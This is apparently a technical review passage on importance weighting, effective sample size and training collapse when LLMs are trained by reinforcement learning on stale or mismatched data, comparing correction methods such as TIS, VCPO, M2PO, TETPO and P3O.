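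*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large the error in the per-token objective could be. For answers of 4,096 tokens, a reward between 0 and 1, and a reverse KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token, the classical bound on the error is 1,677. The paper's tightest bounds are 8.2, or 4.1 with additional information about the policies, which are still more than the largest possible reward. These are worst-case limits and the actual error may be much smaller, but they give little assurance at this length.

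An intermediate option is to weight each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. Given the text so far, the ratios of later tokens average 1, so leaving them out can reduce the weight's variance without introducing bias. Zhang et al. and Lei et al. both prove that this *prefix* weight gives the correct gradient.

Their proofs require each token's advantage to depend only on the text up to that token. In practice, as Zhang and colleagues explain, they give every token the advantage computed from the finished answer's reward, which depends on later text that the behavior policy wrote. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that when all tokens share one advantage, the weight for the whole sequence is the correct one.

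Prefix weights also don't always reduce the variance of the final estimate, because the estimate sums terms whose errors can be correlated. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step example in which the variance is 0.24 with prefix weights and 0.12 with whole-trajectory weights.

Another common choice is the geometric mean of an answer's ratios, which is the whole-trajectory weight raised to the power 1/T. This keeps the weights close to 1, but *VESPO* (2026) points out that it introduces a length-dependent bias. If every ratio is 1.01, a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer both get a weight of 1.01, while their true weights are 2.7 and 21,000.

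| Weight on each token | ESS share for 1,000-token answers in the worked example | What it fails to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Product over the whole answer | 8% | Nothing |
| Product up to that token | 99.75% at the first token, 8% at the last | Later text, if the reward depends on it |
| The token's own ratio | 99.75% | Earlier text, and later text if the reward depends on it |
| Geometric mean over the answer | Almost 100% | Most of the mismatch |

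### Why reweighting can't turn a teacher's text into the student's

Another model's text is usually much further from the learner than a recent snapshot's. Suppose the divergence is 0.1 nats per token, slightly more than the 0.082 that Yu and colleagues found between a student and its own untrained version. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 100 nats. The ESS share is then at most e^−100, and Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives a required sample size of about e^100, or 3 × 10⁴³. A batch of 512 would be large enough only for answers of up to about 62 tokens.

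Per-token weights don't solve this. If the log-ratios were normal, a divergence of 0.1 nats per token would mean a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the first-order approximation would start to fail after about five tokens. Computing the ratios requires the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher and student must share a token vocabulary.

The problem can arise even when the teacher is the same model with extra information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model's first attempts on the second attempts it writes after receiving feedback. According to the paper, even a moderate shift between the first-attempt and second-attempt policies compounds over the tokens into heavy-tailed importance weights. Its distillation method therefore omits the weights and accepts the resulting bias, which the paper describes as mild compared with the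 variance.

### Text the behavior policy cannot write

In the limiting case, where the behavior policy gives zero probability to something the learner can write, both divergences are infinite and no number of samples is enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis rule this case out by assumption, as does *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026).

The ESS may not reflect trajectories that the behavior policy can't produce. Suppose the learner puts 10% of its probability on such trajectories and otherwise has the same preferences as the behavior policy. Every weight in the batch is then 0.9, so the ESS equals the full batch size. The average weight of 0.9 reveals the gap, but not what the missing trajectories contain or what rewards they would have earned.

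A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros mostly come from sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Longer trajectories are more likely to contain an excluded token. If the learner gives these tokens a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, about 63% of its 1,000-token trajectories would contain at least one. Beam's approach applies the same exclusions to the learner's probabilities. This removes the mismatch by changing the policy being trained, so the excluded trajectories still get no training signal.

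In practice, a tiny probability has nearly the same effect as a probability of zero. If the learner has recently developed a bad behavior that the older policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing in any given trajectory, a buffer of a million old trajectories will almost certainly contain no example to penalize. Getting one requires generating new text from a policy that shows the behavior.

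## Does a falling effective sample size explain collapse in asynchronous training?

Some asynchronous runs improve for a long time and then abruptly lose most of their gains in reward within a few updates, which researchers call *collapse*. One explanation is weight degeneracy, in which a few trajectories dominate each update, so the updates become erratic and damage the model. Collapse might instead come from a systematic error in the updates, or from the way training treats a particular group of tokens. The cause matters in practice because a larger batch reduces noise but not systematic error.

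### Effective sample size falls first

Huang and colleagues argue for the variance explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, using trajectories up to 10 updates old. They used *truncated importance sampling* (TIS), multiplying each answer's contribution by its whole-trajectory weight and capping the weights at 8. During training, the ESS as a share of the batch declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the two policies then spiked, and both the reward and the accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply. The same sequence occurred when they trained Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using trajectories up to 12 updates old.

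The GSM8K run had a second source of mismatch, numerical differences between the engines. The team deliberately used a generation of GPUs on which, according to earlier work, these differences can cause collapse even without lag. Their synchronous run trained smoothly, so the lag did make a difference, but the falling ESS reflects both problems.

In a third task, trajectories could run to 12,288 tokens and five rounds of tool use. TIS collapsed at a lag of only two updates, which is consistent with the effect of length on whole-trajectory weights. Even on-policy batches had an ESS share of about 0.55 in this task, yet the synchronous run learned normally. So there is no universal ESS share at which training fails.

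### Does the order of events show cause?

The fact that the ESS falls before the KL divergence spikes is only weak evidence that the fall causes collapse. The ESS share and the KL divergence both measure the distance between the same two policies, and the ESS share is more sensitive. A divergence of 0.005 nats per token would be hard to see on a graph that later spikes to 1 nat, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 5 nats, which limits the ESS share to about 0.7%. The ESS would therefore fall first even if something else were making the policies diverge.

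The graph may also show the ESS of different weights from those used in the update. Huang and colleagues compute the ESS from uncapped weights in their own method, VCPO, and probably did so here too, but the update used weights capped at 8. If a batch has 511 weights of 1 and one of 10,000, the uncapped ESS is 1.1 but the capped ESS is 468. If the other 511 weights are 0.01 instead, the uncapped ESS is still about 1, but the capped ESS is 2.7. So we can't tell from the uncapped ESS how far a few answers dominated the updates.

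The learning rate, which scales every update, could be a common cause of the falling ESS and the collapse. When the team cut it tenfold, the MATH run became more stable, with an ESS share similar to VCPO's. Smaller updates slow the policy's drift, so they would keep the ESS high and delay collapse whether or not a falling ESS causes collapse.

The team's best evidence of causation comes from changing the baseline, the amount subtracted from each reward. One component of VCPO chooses the baseline that minimizes the variance of the update, and the MATH run stayed stable with this component alone. With exact importance weights, a constant baseline has no effect on the average update, so the benefit would have to come from lower variance. With capped weights, however, a constant baseline can change the average update. In the two-answer example, a cap of 2 lowers the average update from the correct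 0.25 to 0.2, and a baseline of 0.5 raises it to 0.225. The new baseline may therefore have changed the bias as well as the variance.

### Collapse without whole-trajectory weights

Song and colleagues studied standard GRPO, which uses clipped per-token ratios and no whole-trajectory weights. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on MATH, sending the learner's weights to the generation engine once every S updates. They varied S and the learning rate. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

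| Updates between synchronizations (S) | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run in which S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above collapsed. A further run of the 3-billion-parameter model at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

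Among the runs that collapsed, the timing of the collapse depended only on the learning rate. The number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every run. This measurement is coarse because the team could date a collapse only to the nearest synchronization. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on a different set of maths problems, followed the same inverse relation with a constant twice as large. The team tested that model only at S = 16, so its results don't show whether the timing is independent of S.

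The stability boundary doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because S times the learning rate limits how far the policy can move between synchronizations, and both the ESS and any bias depend on that distance. The timing of the failures is harder to explain by variance. Each synchronization brings the two policies back together and restores the ESS, yet some runs survived nine synchronizations and failed at the tenth, so something must have accumulated across cycles.

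### A push in a persistent direction

Song and colleagues propose that the learner drifts steadily in one direction:

1. Stale data add a systematic error to each update. The maximum size of this error grows as the learner moves away from the last synchronized copy, and returns to zero at the next synchronization.
2. If the error points the way the learner has just been moving, it pushes the learner further in that direction.
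3. If the direction persists after synchronization, the next cycle continues the drift. The feedback grows with S times the learning rate. Below a threshold the drift dies out, and above it the drift sustains itself.
4. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales its steps, so a stronger push doesn't produce a proportionally larger step. The drift settles at a roughly constant speed per unit of learning rate, and the model breaks after covering a fixed distance.

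This account doesn't require a few examples to dominate the updates. It also fits the timing better than random wandering does. Under random wandering, the distance covered is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of updates, so a rate ten times lower would take 100 times as many updates to cover the same distance. In the runs at S = 32, the lower rate took only ten times as many, 320 compared with 32.

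Repeated runs suggest the same thing. The team trained the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 with three random seeds, which change the order of the data and the sampled answers. At each of the four learning rates in the table, all three runs collapsed at the same synchronization. If a few unlucky trajectories had caused the collapses, the timing should have varied more.

However, the mechanism is largely untested. The theory limits the size of the error but not its direction. In a simplified version of GRPO with very large groups, normalizing the rewards reinforces the drift on prompts the model solves less than half the time and opposes it on easier ones. In groups of two or three, normalization has no effect on the drift, and clipping tends to oppose it. Song and colleagues list the missing measurements, such as comparing stale and fresh updates for the same learner and checking whether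 the drift keeps its direction across cycles.

### Failed answers and the tokens that follow a trigger

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, looked for the tokens responsible for collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, generating new data only once every 1,024 updates. GRPO's usual limits on the token ratio, 0.8 to 1.2, clipped so many tokens that learning leveled off early. With limits of 0 to 5, the model improved much faster at first but then collapsed.

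In the runs that collapsed, the average ratio fell sharply for tokens from below-average answers, which have a negative advantage. Because all the data came from one frozen policy, hundreds of consecutive updates suppressed the same kinds of answers.

The team called a token a trigger if it had a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001. They then removed different parts of the below-average answers that contained a trigger.

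| Tokens removed from those answers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| Trigger tokens only | Collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole answer | Stable |

The low-ratio tokens marked where the problem began, but the later tokens caused most of the damage because per-token weighting ignores the preceding text. Suppose a low-ratio token has a ratio of 0.0001 and the next token has a ratio of 0.9. Per-token weighting gives the next token a weight of 0.9, while the prefix weight, which accounts for the preceding text, would be 0.00009. Training therefore keeps substantially changing how the model continues text that it would almost never write.

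This explanation attributes the harm to bias from omitting whole-trajectory weights, which would have nearly removed these answers from the update. An ESS computed from per-token weights could easily fail to reveal the problem, because a ratio of 0.9 looks ordinary.

Removing tokens is a better test of cause than watching which curve falls first, but the results have another possible explanation. Triggers are rare and have tiny gradients, while the later tokens made up about 12% of all tokens in the first quarter of a full run. Removing the later tokens therefore removes much more of the downward pressure on failed answers than removing the triggers does, and this difference could explain the results. None of the five versions removed an equally large random set of negative-advantage tokens, which would have separated the two effects.

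In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) had earlier blamed negative-advantage tokens more generally. In their GRPO runs, these tokens outnumbered the positive ones and contributed more to the loss, partly because the model wrote longer answers to harder problems. Performance fell when the update included more low-probability negative tokens and rose when it included more low-probability positive ones. But a model also writes longer answers to hard problems when it trains on-policy, and their on-policy runs were stable, so the imbalance can't explain by itself why stale data cause collapse. Tian and colleagues' account offers an explanation, because the preceding text becomes less likely only as the learner moves away from the behavior policy.

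### A setup error that looked like weight degeneracy

A fall in effective sample size (ESS) before a collapse does not rule out other causes. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes a case where it would have been a mistake to stop looking for them after seeing the ESS fall.

Pan compared TIS with a new method called SAN, which gives less weight to tokens with unusually low probability under the learner's policy and doesn't use the behavior policy's probabilities. In a small single-GPU trainer with data up to 32 updates old, all four TIS runs ended with a reward of .002 or less, while SAN ended between .73 and .86. In the TIS logs, the ESS fell, many token weights approached zero, and then the gradients grew sharply, which fits the variance explanation well.

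Until the trainer's replay queue was full, it supplied its oldest batch every time, so the first 33 updates all used the same 48 answers. Pan fixed this by filling the queue with 33 different batches before training began. The model, learning rate, batch size and schedule of data ages stayed the same. TIS then learned steadily and reached a reward of .70 in both runs.

So data 32 updates old were not enough to make TIS collapse in this setup. But SAN learned under the faulty queue, which suggests that the repetition did its damage through the importance weights. Repeating one batch may have pushed the learner's probabilities for those answers far from the recorded ones. A falling ESS could then have been a real step between the repetition and the collapse. TIS didn't always collapse under the faulty queue, though. In the original experiments on other models, and with a less resource-intensive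 form of fine-tuning, it ended between .57 and .82.

A line-by-line review of the code and logs turned up three more problems, mostly in a second setup built on the open-source library verl.

| Problem | What looked normal | Consequence | Pan's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clipping rule compared the learner with its own recomputed probabilities | Clipping never activated | Every ratio was 1, so these runs had no off-policy correction | Log the ratio to the probability recorded at generation |
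| The launch script dropped the random seed for TIS | Each run had its own label and result | Three TIS runs used the same data order | Print each run's final settings and compare the first prompts |
| The replay queue repeated its first batch | The data had the intended age | TIS failed | Count the distinct batches |
| Two variants of SAN used different formulas from their descriptions | Short test runs worked | The comparison varied two things at once | Compare the code's loss and gradient with the equation |

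Pan also recommends finding where each baseline starts to fail, comparing methods seed by seed, and checking the code and logs against every claim. In the verl setup, when the generation engine received new weights every 64 updates, correcting the seeds reduced SAN's lead to an average of 0.9 points.

Every ratio equaled 1 in the runs with the clipping error, so they were GRPO without importance weighting. When the generation engine received new model weights only every 96 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K ended between .10 and .28 across three seeds. With TIS, which used the recorded probabilities, it ended between .76 and .79. Leaving out the importance weights caused the failure in this case. Equal importance weights can't degenerate, so collapse doesn't require weight degeneracy.

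The same experiments show that Song and colleagues' boundary transfers poorly between setups. With a refresh every 64 updates, the uncorrected runs still had accuracies of .74 to .78 after 100 updates, even though their refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, 40 times the value at which the Llama runs collapsed. Some of these runs might have collapsed later, since one longer run peaked at .82 and ended at .72 after 300 updates.

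### Correctly weighted runs can also collapse

Pan (2026) had already looked for the limits of TIS in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and task. This version of TIS weights each token separately and caps the weight at 2. With a refresh every 96 updates, all three seeds were stable for 300 updates. With a refresh every 192 updates, all three reached about .80 accuracy and then fell to between .32 and .53 at update 190, just before the refresh.

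By update 110, the divergence was already about 0.12 nats per token, or about 24 nats over a 200-token answer. If the KL divergence is similar in both directions, whole-trajectory weights would have been severely degenerate by then. Yet accuracy kept improving for about another 50 updates. A tiny whole-trajectory ESS is therefore not sufficient for collapse when the update uses capped per-token weights.

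The severe drop came 5 to 20 updates after the divergence passed 1 nat per token. At that level, the learner assigns a typical recorded token about 37% of the probability it had when the older policy generated it. Because the weights are capped at 2, a few of them can't dominate the update. A more likely cause of the drop is bias from the cap and from not correcting for the preceding text, though this experiment doesn't separate that bias from other effects of the drift.

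Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, connect the ESS to an explanation based on bias. They trained small Qwen3 models for 40 updates on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, without refreshing the generation engine. The 0.6-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 0.2% without importance weights, 20.9% with capped per-token weights, and 46.5% with on-policy training.

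With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the weighted runs at first stayed as close to on-policy training as two on-policy runs are to each other. They moved away at update 11, when the ESS share fell below one half. The team proposes a feedback loop in which stale data bias the update, the biased update increases the lag, and the larger lag increases the next bias. In this explanation, importance weights interrupt the loop only while they remain fairly even, so a falling ESS marks the point at which the correction stops working and the bias causes the collapse. Refreshing the generation engine at that point prevented later collapses, but fresh data would help under any of these explanations.

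Noise from the weights can still be harmful. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares ways of handling data up to 32 updates old, using a model of about 1 billion parameters on GSM8K. Accuracy was .481 and .491 in two runs that ignored the staleness, and .480 and .463 in two runs with uncapped per-token weights. On-policy training reached .526, and two methods with clipped ratios matched it. Omitting the weights and leaving them uncapped both reduced accuracy without causing a collapse.

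### Which claims the evidence supports

A falling effective sample size is a useful warning that the learner has moved far from the policy that generated its data. It may also contribute to collapse when the update uses whole-trajectory weights, as in Huang and colleagues' runs. But it doesn't explain collapse in general, because training can collapse when all the weights are equal, and can keep improving when whole-trajectory weights would be useless. Bias that builds on itself explains more of the results, although the evidence for exactly how this happens is incomplete. The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are maths problems.

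| Work | Models and tasks | Repeats | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B on MATH; Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K | Representative runs | The ESS can fall before the reward does |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 1B and 3B on MATH; Qwen3-8B on other maths problems | One seed for most runs, three for the 3B model at S = 32 | The interval and learning rate jointly determine stability, and the learning rate sets the time to collapse |
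| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems | Not stated | Updates on tokens after a trigger drive collapse under loose clipping |
| Pan, on setup errors | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K | Three seeds with a refresh every 96 updates, two with the repaired queue | Collapse doesn't require unequal weights, and a falling ESS doesn't identify its original cause |
| Pan, on refresh intervals | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K | Three seeds | Capped per-token weights extend the usable lag but have a limit |
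| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B on Countdown | Three runs per configuration | A falling ESS can mark where importance weighting stops controlling the bias |

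## What do the corrections for stale data achieve, and what do they cost?

Corrections for stale data limit how much some trajectories or tokens can affect an update. In the best results, a model learns from old data about as well as from fresh data, in much less time. The corrections also introduce bias, because they mostly reduce the influence of outputs that the learner is now likely to produce but the old policy rarely produced. Some methods that worked in their developers' tests failed in other setups, and in one comparison, discarding old data worked better than correcting for its age.

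### Capping or discarding large weights

If a batch of eight trajectories has the same weights as the poll, seven of 1 and one of 20, the learner is 20 times as likely as the old policy to generate the trajectory with weight 20. Capping that weight, as TIS does, raises the ESS but gives the trajectory a smaller share of the update than it should have.

| Treatment | Heavy trajectory's weight | ESS (out of 8) | Its share of the total weight |
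|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 20 | 1.8 | 74% |
| Cap of 8 | 8 | 3.2 | 53% |
| Cap of 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 22% |
| Discard weights above 8 | 0 | 7.0 | 0% |
| Geometric mean, 1,000-token answers | 1.003 | 8.0 | 12.5% |
| No weights | 1 | 8.0 | 12.5% |

Capping the weights makes the update steadier but changes the objective it optimizes. Suppose an output has probability q under the old policy and p under the learner. The output appears in the data in proportion to q, and its weight is the smaller of p/q and the cap c, so its average contribution is the smaller of p and cq. In the two-answer example, a cap of 2 reduces answer A's contribution from 0.5 to 0.4 and leaves B's at 0.5. A's share falls from 50% to 44%, closer to the old policy's 20%.

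A higher effective sample size doesn't guarantee a more stable run. In GSM8K runs with data up to 12 updates old, Huang and colleagues compared caps of 2 and 8 on whole-trajectory weights, per-token ratios and geometric means. None of these reliably prevented collapse. A cap of 8 on whole-trajectory weights delayed it longest, even though a cap of 2 makes the weights more even and so gives a higher effective sample size.

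*Masking* discards examples whose weights fall outside a chosen range. In the same experiments, masking whole trajectories discarded nearly all of them at both thresholds, so the model had almost nothing to learn from.

*Group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO) applies one limit to the whole answer, based on the geometric mean of its token ratios. The table shows that this mean barely corrects for the difference between the policies.

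GRPO takes its limit from *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a 2017 method. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. This keeps an update from pushing a token's probability further in a direction it has already moved. It doesn't limit every weight, since a token with a ratio of 20 and a negative advantage keeps its full weight.

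### Separating the age of the data from the size of the update

With stale data, a token's ratio can be outside PPO's clipping range before the update begins. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2, and the learner gave it 0.5 when it started on the current batch and now gives it 0.55. PPO computes a ratio of 2.75 and, if the advantage is positive, clips it, so the token contributes no gradient even though training on this batch has raised its probability by only 10%.

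*Decoupled PPO* uses a recent snapshot of the learner as the reference for clipping. Suppose an action has probability 0.55 under the learner, 0.5 under the snapshot and 0.2 under the policy that generated the data. The ratio to the snapshot is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, which is within the clipping range. A separate weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, usually capped, corrects for the age of the data. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman proposed this objective in 2022, and the asynchronous training system AReaL adopted it in 2025.

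The separation matters only if the learner makes several updates on each batch. Fakoor and colleagues point out that if the system takes the snapshot just before a single update, the snapshot and the learner are identical. The clipping ratio is then always 1, and the method reduces to capped per-token weights.

### Removing only the most extreme tokens

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) argue in *Prosperity before Collapse* that ordinary clipping discards the most useful parts of stale data. They examined 90 million training tokens from a run with data 256 updates old. The further a token's ratio was from 1, the less certain the model tended to be about which token to write. These uncertain choices are often where the model has most to learn. When they removed clipping, the model at first learned faster than with clipping, sometimes as fast as in on-policy training, but then collapsed.

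M2PO squares each token's log-ratio and averages the squares over the tokens that PPO could clip. While the average exceeds 0.04, it removes the token with the largest square. Squaring stops opposite changes from canceling. For example, ratios of 2 and 0.5 have log-ratios that average zero, but the squared log-ratios average 0.48.

Whether M2PO keeps a token depends on the rest of the batch. A token with a ratio of 20 has a squared log-ratio of about 9. If every other token in the batch has a ratio of 1, the average squared log-ratio is 0.009 in a batch of 1,000 tokens, so M2PO keeps the token, but 0.09 in a batch of 100, so M2PO removes it. If the token's advantage is positive, PPO would clip it in either batch.

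The team trained six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on eight maths benchmarks. The stale training data was at least 256 updates old. Models trained with GRPO had an average accuracy 2.6 to 10.6 points lower when the training data was stale than when it was fresh. Models trained with M2PO on stale data scored from 0.5 points below to 3.6 points above those trained with GRPO on fresh data. On the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of stale tokens, while M2PO removed 0.06%.

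These results show that very old data can still be useful, but its age may still hurt performance. The main comparison has no M2PO run on fresh data, so it can't separate the effect of staleness from the benefit of a better objective. The reported scores also come from the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, so they can hide a later decline.

Two other teams had less success with M2PO. When Huang and colleagues used it on GSM8K with lags of up to 12 updates, it sometimes removed nearly every token, and training collapsed. They suspect the mix of ages within each batch was the cause, because batches in the original experiments had nearly uniform staleness. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested random lags of 1 to 32 updates, and M2PO's accuracy peaked early and then declined, though it still finished above GRPO. So the maximum lag isn't enough to describe how difficult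 a batch of stale data is to train on.

### Using the effective sample size to set the correction

A fixed cap treats every batch alike. Three methods instead adjust the correction according to the ESS of the current data.

**VCPO.** Huang and colleagues combine a cap of 8 on whole-trajectory weights with smaller updates when the ESS is low:

learning rate = usual rate × √(current ESS share / on-policy ESS share)

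If the on-policy share is 1 and the current share is 0.25, the rule halves the learning rate. It adapts a common heuristic for the Adam family of optimizers, which scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, by replacing the batch size with the ESS. This ESS uses the uncapped weights, so it still reflects a growing mismatch when the cap applies.

The formula for VCPO's variance-minimizing baseline is

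b = Σ w²‖g‖²R / Σ w²‖g‖²

For each trajectory, w is the weight, R is the reward, and ‖g‖ is the size of its gradient. Suppose all eight gradients are the same size, only the heavy trajectory earns a reward of 1, and no cap applies. The baseline is then 400/407 ≈ 0.983. The heavy trajectory's reward exceeds the baseline by 0.017, so its coefficient in the update is 20 × 0.017 = 0.34. If the baseline were the ordinary average reward, the coefficient would be 17.5.

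This correction largely stops one trajectory from dominating the update, but it nearly removes the contribution of the only successful trajectory. The baseline can also introduce bias because it depends on the trajectories in the batch. Computing the baseline in a single pass adds 19% to the time per training step and 14% to memory use.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
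| MATH-500 | Synchronous | 72.0% | 134.4 |
| MATH-500 | VCPO, lag up to 10 | 71.6% | 92.8 |
| Countdown | Synchronous | 38.4% | 143.2 |
| Countdown | VCPO, lag up to 10 | 41.9% | 89.6 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | Synchronous | 26.7% | 420.2 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | VCPO, lag up to 2 | 27.8% | 168.9 |

On MATH-500, asynchronous training with VCPO used 31% fewer GPU hours than synchronous training and reached nearly the same accuracy. The saving was 60% on the tool-use task, which has much longer rollouts. These comparisons measure the combined effect of asynchronous training and VCPO, since the synchronous runs didn't use the correction.

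The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with lags of up to 128 updates. Training stayed stable and matched the synchronous run, but the speed gain had already leveled off at a lag of 10. Among the simpler alternatives, the tenfold lower learning rate made the MATH run more stable but slowed learning and reduced final accuracy. A small penalty for moving away from a reference model lowered peak accuracy and didn't prevent collapse.

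**TETPO** (Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues) raises every weight in a group of answers to a power α between 0 and 1. It uses the largest α that keeps the ESS at or above 85% of the group size. In a group of eight answers, seven with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 20, α is about 0.31, which reduces the 20 to 2.5 and gives an ESS of 6.8.

Unlike a cap, this also changes small weights. With the same α, a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.24. Before the method rescales the group, an answer that the learner has almost stopped writing therefore counts about 24 times as much as it should. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, the new weights correspond to a blend of the two policies proportional to p^α × q^(1−α). In the two-answer example, an α of 0.5 gives A a probability of one third, between the old policy's 0.2 and the learner's 0.5.

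TETPO, M2PO and GRPO were compared on two small models, with lags of up to 32 updates and three random seeds. Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy across five maths benchmarks was 44.4% with TETPO, 42.3% with M2PO and 34.2% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 18.5%, 15.6% and 12.6%. The main comparison has no on-policy run, so it doesn't show how much staleness still reduced accuracy.

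The ESS target guarantees fairly even weights, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate update. Setting α to 0, for example, would always give a perfect ESS, because it ignores the difference between the policies. TETPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which can remove an answer from the update even though tempering alone never gives an answer zero weight. In the group of eight, TETPO divides the weights by their average, which reduces the weight of 2.5 to 2.1. If that answer has a positive advantage, clipping then removes it from the update.

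**P3O**, from Fakoor and colleagues, caps the per-token ratios at their ESS share. It also adds a penalty, with strength 1 minus the ESS share, that pulls the learner toward the behavior policy. If the eight weights were token ratios, the cap would be 0.22, every token would get that weight, and the penalty's strength would be 0.78. Real batches contain many more tokens, and their ESS share is usually much closer to 1.

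The practical benefit of P3O is less tuning, because it has no clipping range to choose. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it reached a final training reward of 0.510, while GRPO reached 0.196, 0.467 and 0.514 with clipping ranges of ±0.2, ±0.4 and ±0.6.

### Fresh data from a lower-precision engine

A mismatch between generation and training can ruin a run even when every trajectory comes from the current weights. Fakoor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in a 16-bit number format but generated its answers in FP8, an 8-bit format that can be faster. The system made one update per batch, so no data were stale.

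GRPO and P3O performed similarly at first. By iteration 30, GRPO had fallen below the untrained model on all five maths benchmarks, while P3O was above it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.7% | 12.1% | 22.8% |
| GRPO, iteration 15 | 15.4% | 25.0% | 49.9% |
| GRPO, iteration 30 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| P3O, iteration 15 | 15.8% | 23.8% | 47.8% |
| P3O, iteration 30 | 17.3% | 25.4% | 52.9% |

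Each result comes from a single run, and GRPO had no separate correction for the mismatch between engines. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary clipping can fail under FP8, but not that P3O is better than TIS. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, neither method's reward deteriorated.

Using more precise numbers reduces the mismatch at its source. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision than the usual one, delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. Those runs also used stale data, which more precise numbers can't correct.

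### When the old probabilities are missing or wrong

An exact correction requires the probability that the behavior policy gave each token. Decoupled methods can also require the probability that the training engine would have given that token with the behavior policy's weights. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* why this second probability is often unavailable.

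Suppose the generation engine recorded a probability of 0.20, the training engine would have computed 0.25 with the same weights, and the current learner computes 0.275. The full ratio is

0.275/0.20 = (0.25/0.20) × (0.275/0.25) = 1.25 × 1.10

The factor of 1.25 comes from the difference between engines, and the factor of 1.10 comes from learning since the data was generated. The two factors need different limits. A filter for numerical errors should treat ratios above and below 1 alike, whereas PPO's limit depends on the sign of the advantage.

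The old weights may be gone by the time the trajectory reaches the trainer, which makes the 0.25 unavailable. If the system substitutes the current learner's 0.275, the overall ratio is still correct, but its two factors change. The learning factor becomes 1, so PPO's clipping has no effect. The engine factor becomes 1.375, so a filter meant for numerical errors may discard the token because it is old.

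Guan and colleagues describe three ways to get the exact number:

- Save old versions of the weights and reload them when needed. This takes memory and time, especially if several versions wrote one trajectory.
- Run a separate model to compute the old probabilities. This takes hardware away from other work.
- Pause generation before each update and score the unfinished trajectories while the old weights are still loaded. This saves memory but interrupts generation.

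Estimating the missing probability by interpolating between the recorded one and the learner's takes less computation. A-3PO, the faster correction in the earlier timing comparison, does this. Guan and colleagues prove that common forms of interpolation only change the effective clipping limits. For instance, if the estimate is the geometric mean of the two probabilities, the new ratio is the square root of the full ratio, so limiting it to 1.2 is the same as limiting the full ratio to 1.44.

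*Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* uses a moving average of the learner's recent weights as the reference, which only approximates the version that generated the data. According to its conference abstract, this improved training speed and final performance with much less overhead than recovering the old logits exactly.

Methods that use only the full ratio, including TIS, VCPO and P3O, don't need the missing number, but they do need the recorded probabilities to match the way the engine sampled. In one experiment, Fakoor and colleagues changed the sampling *temperature*, a setting that makes likely tokens more or less dominant, but their engine recorded the probabilities before applying it. With only two possible tokens, a temperature of 0.6 turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.91 and 0.09. If the learner still gives the rarer token a probability of 0.2, that token's true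 weight is about 2.2, but the recorded probabilities give a weight of 1.

The ESS could not show this mismatch. At a temperature of 0.6, both GRPO and P3O collapsed. At 1.2, GRPO collapsed on the larger of two models and P3O did not collapse, but P3O's weights weren't correcting for the temperature in that case either.

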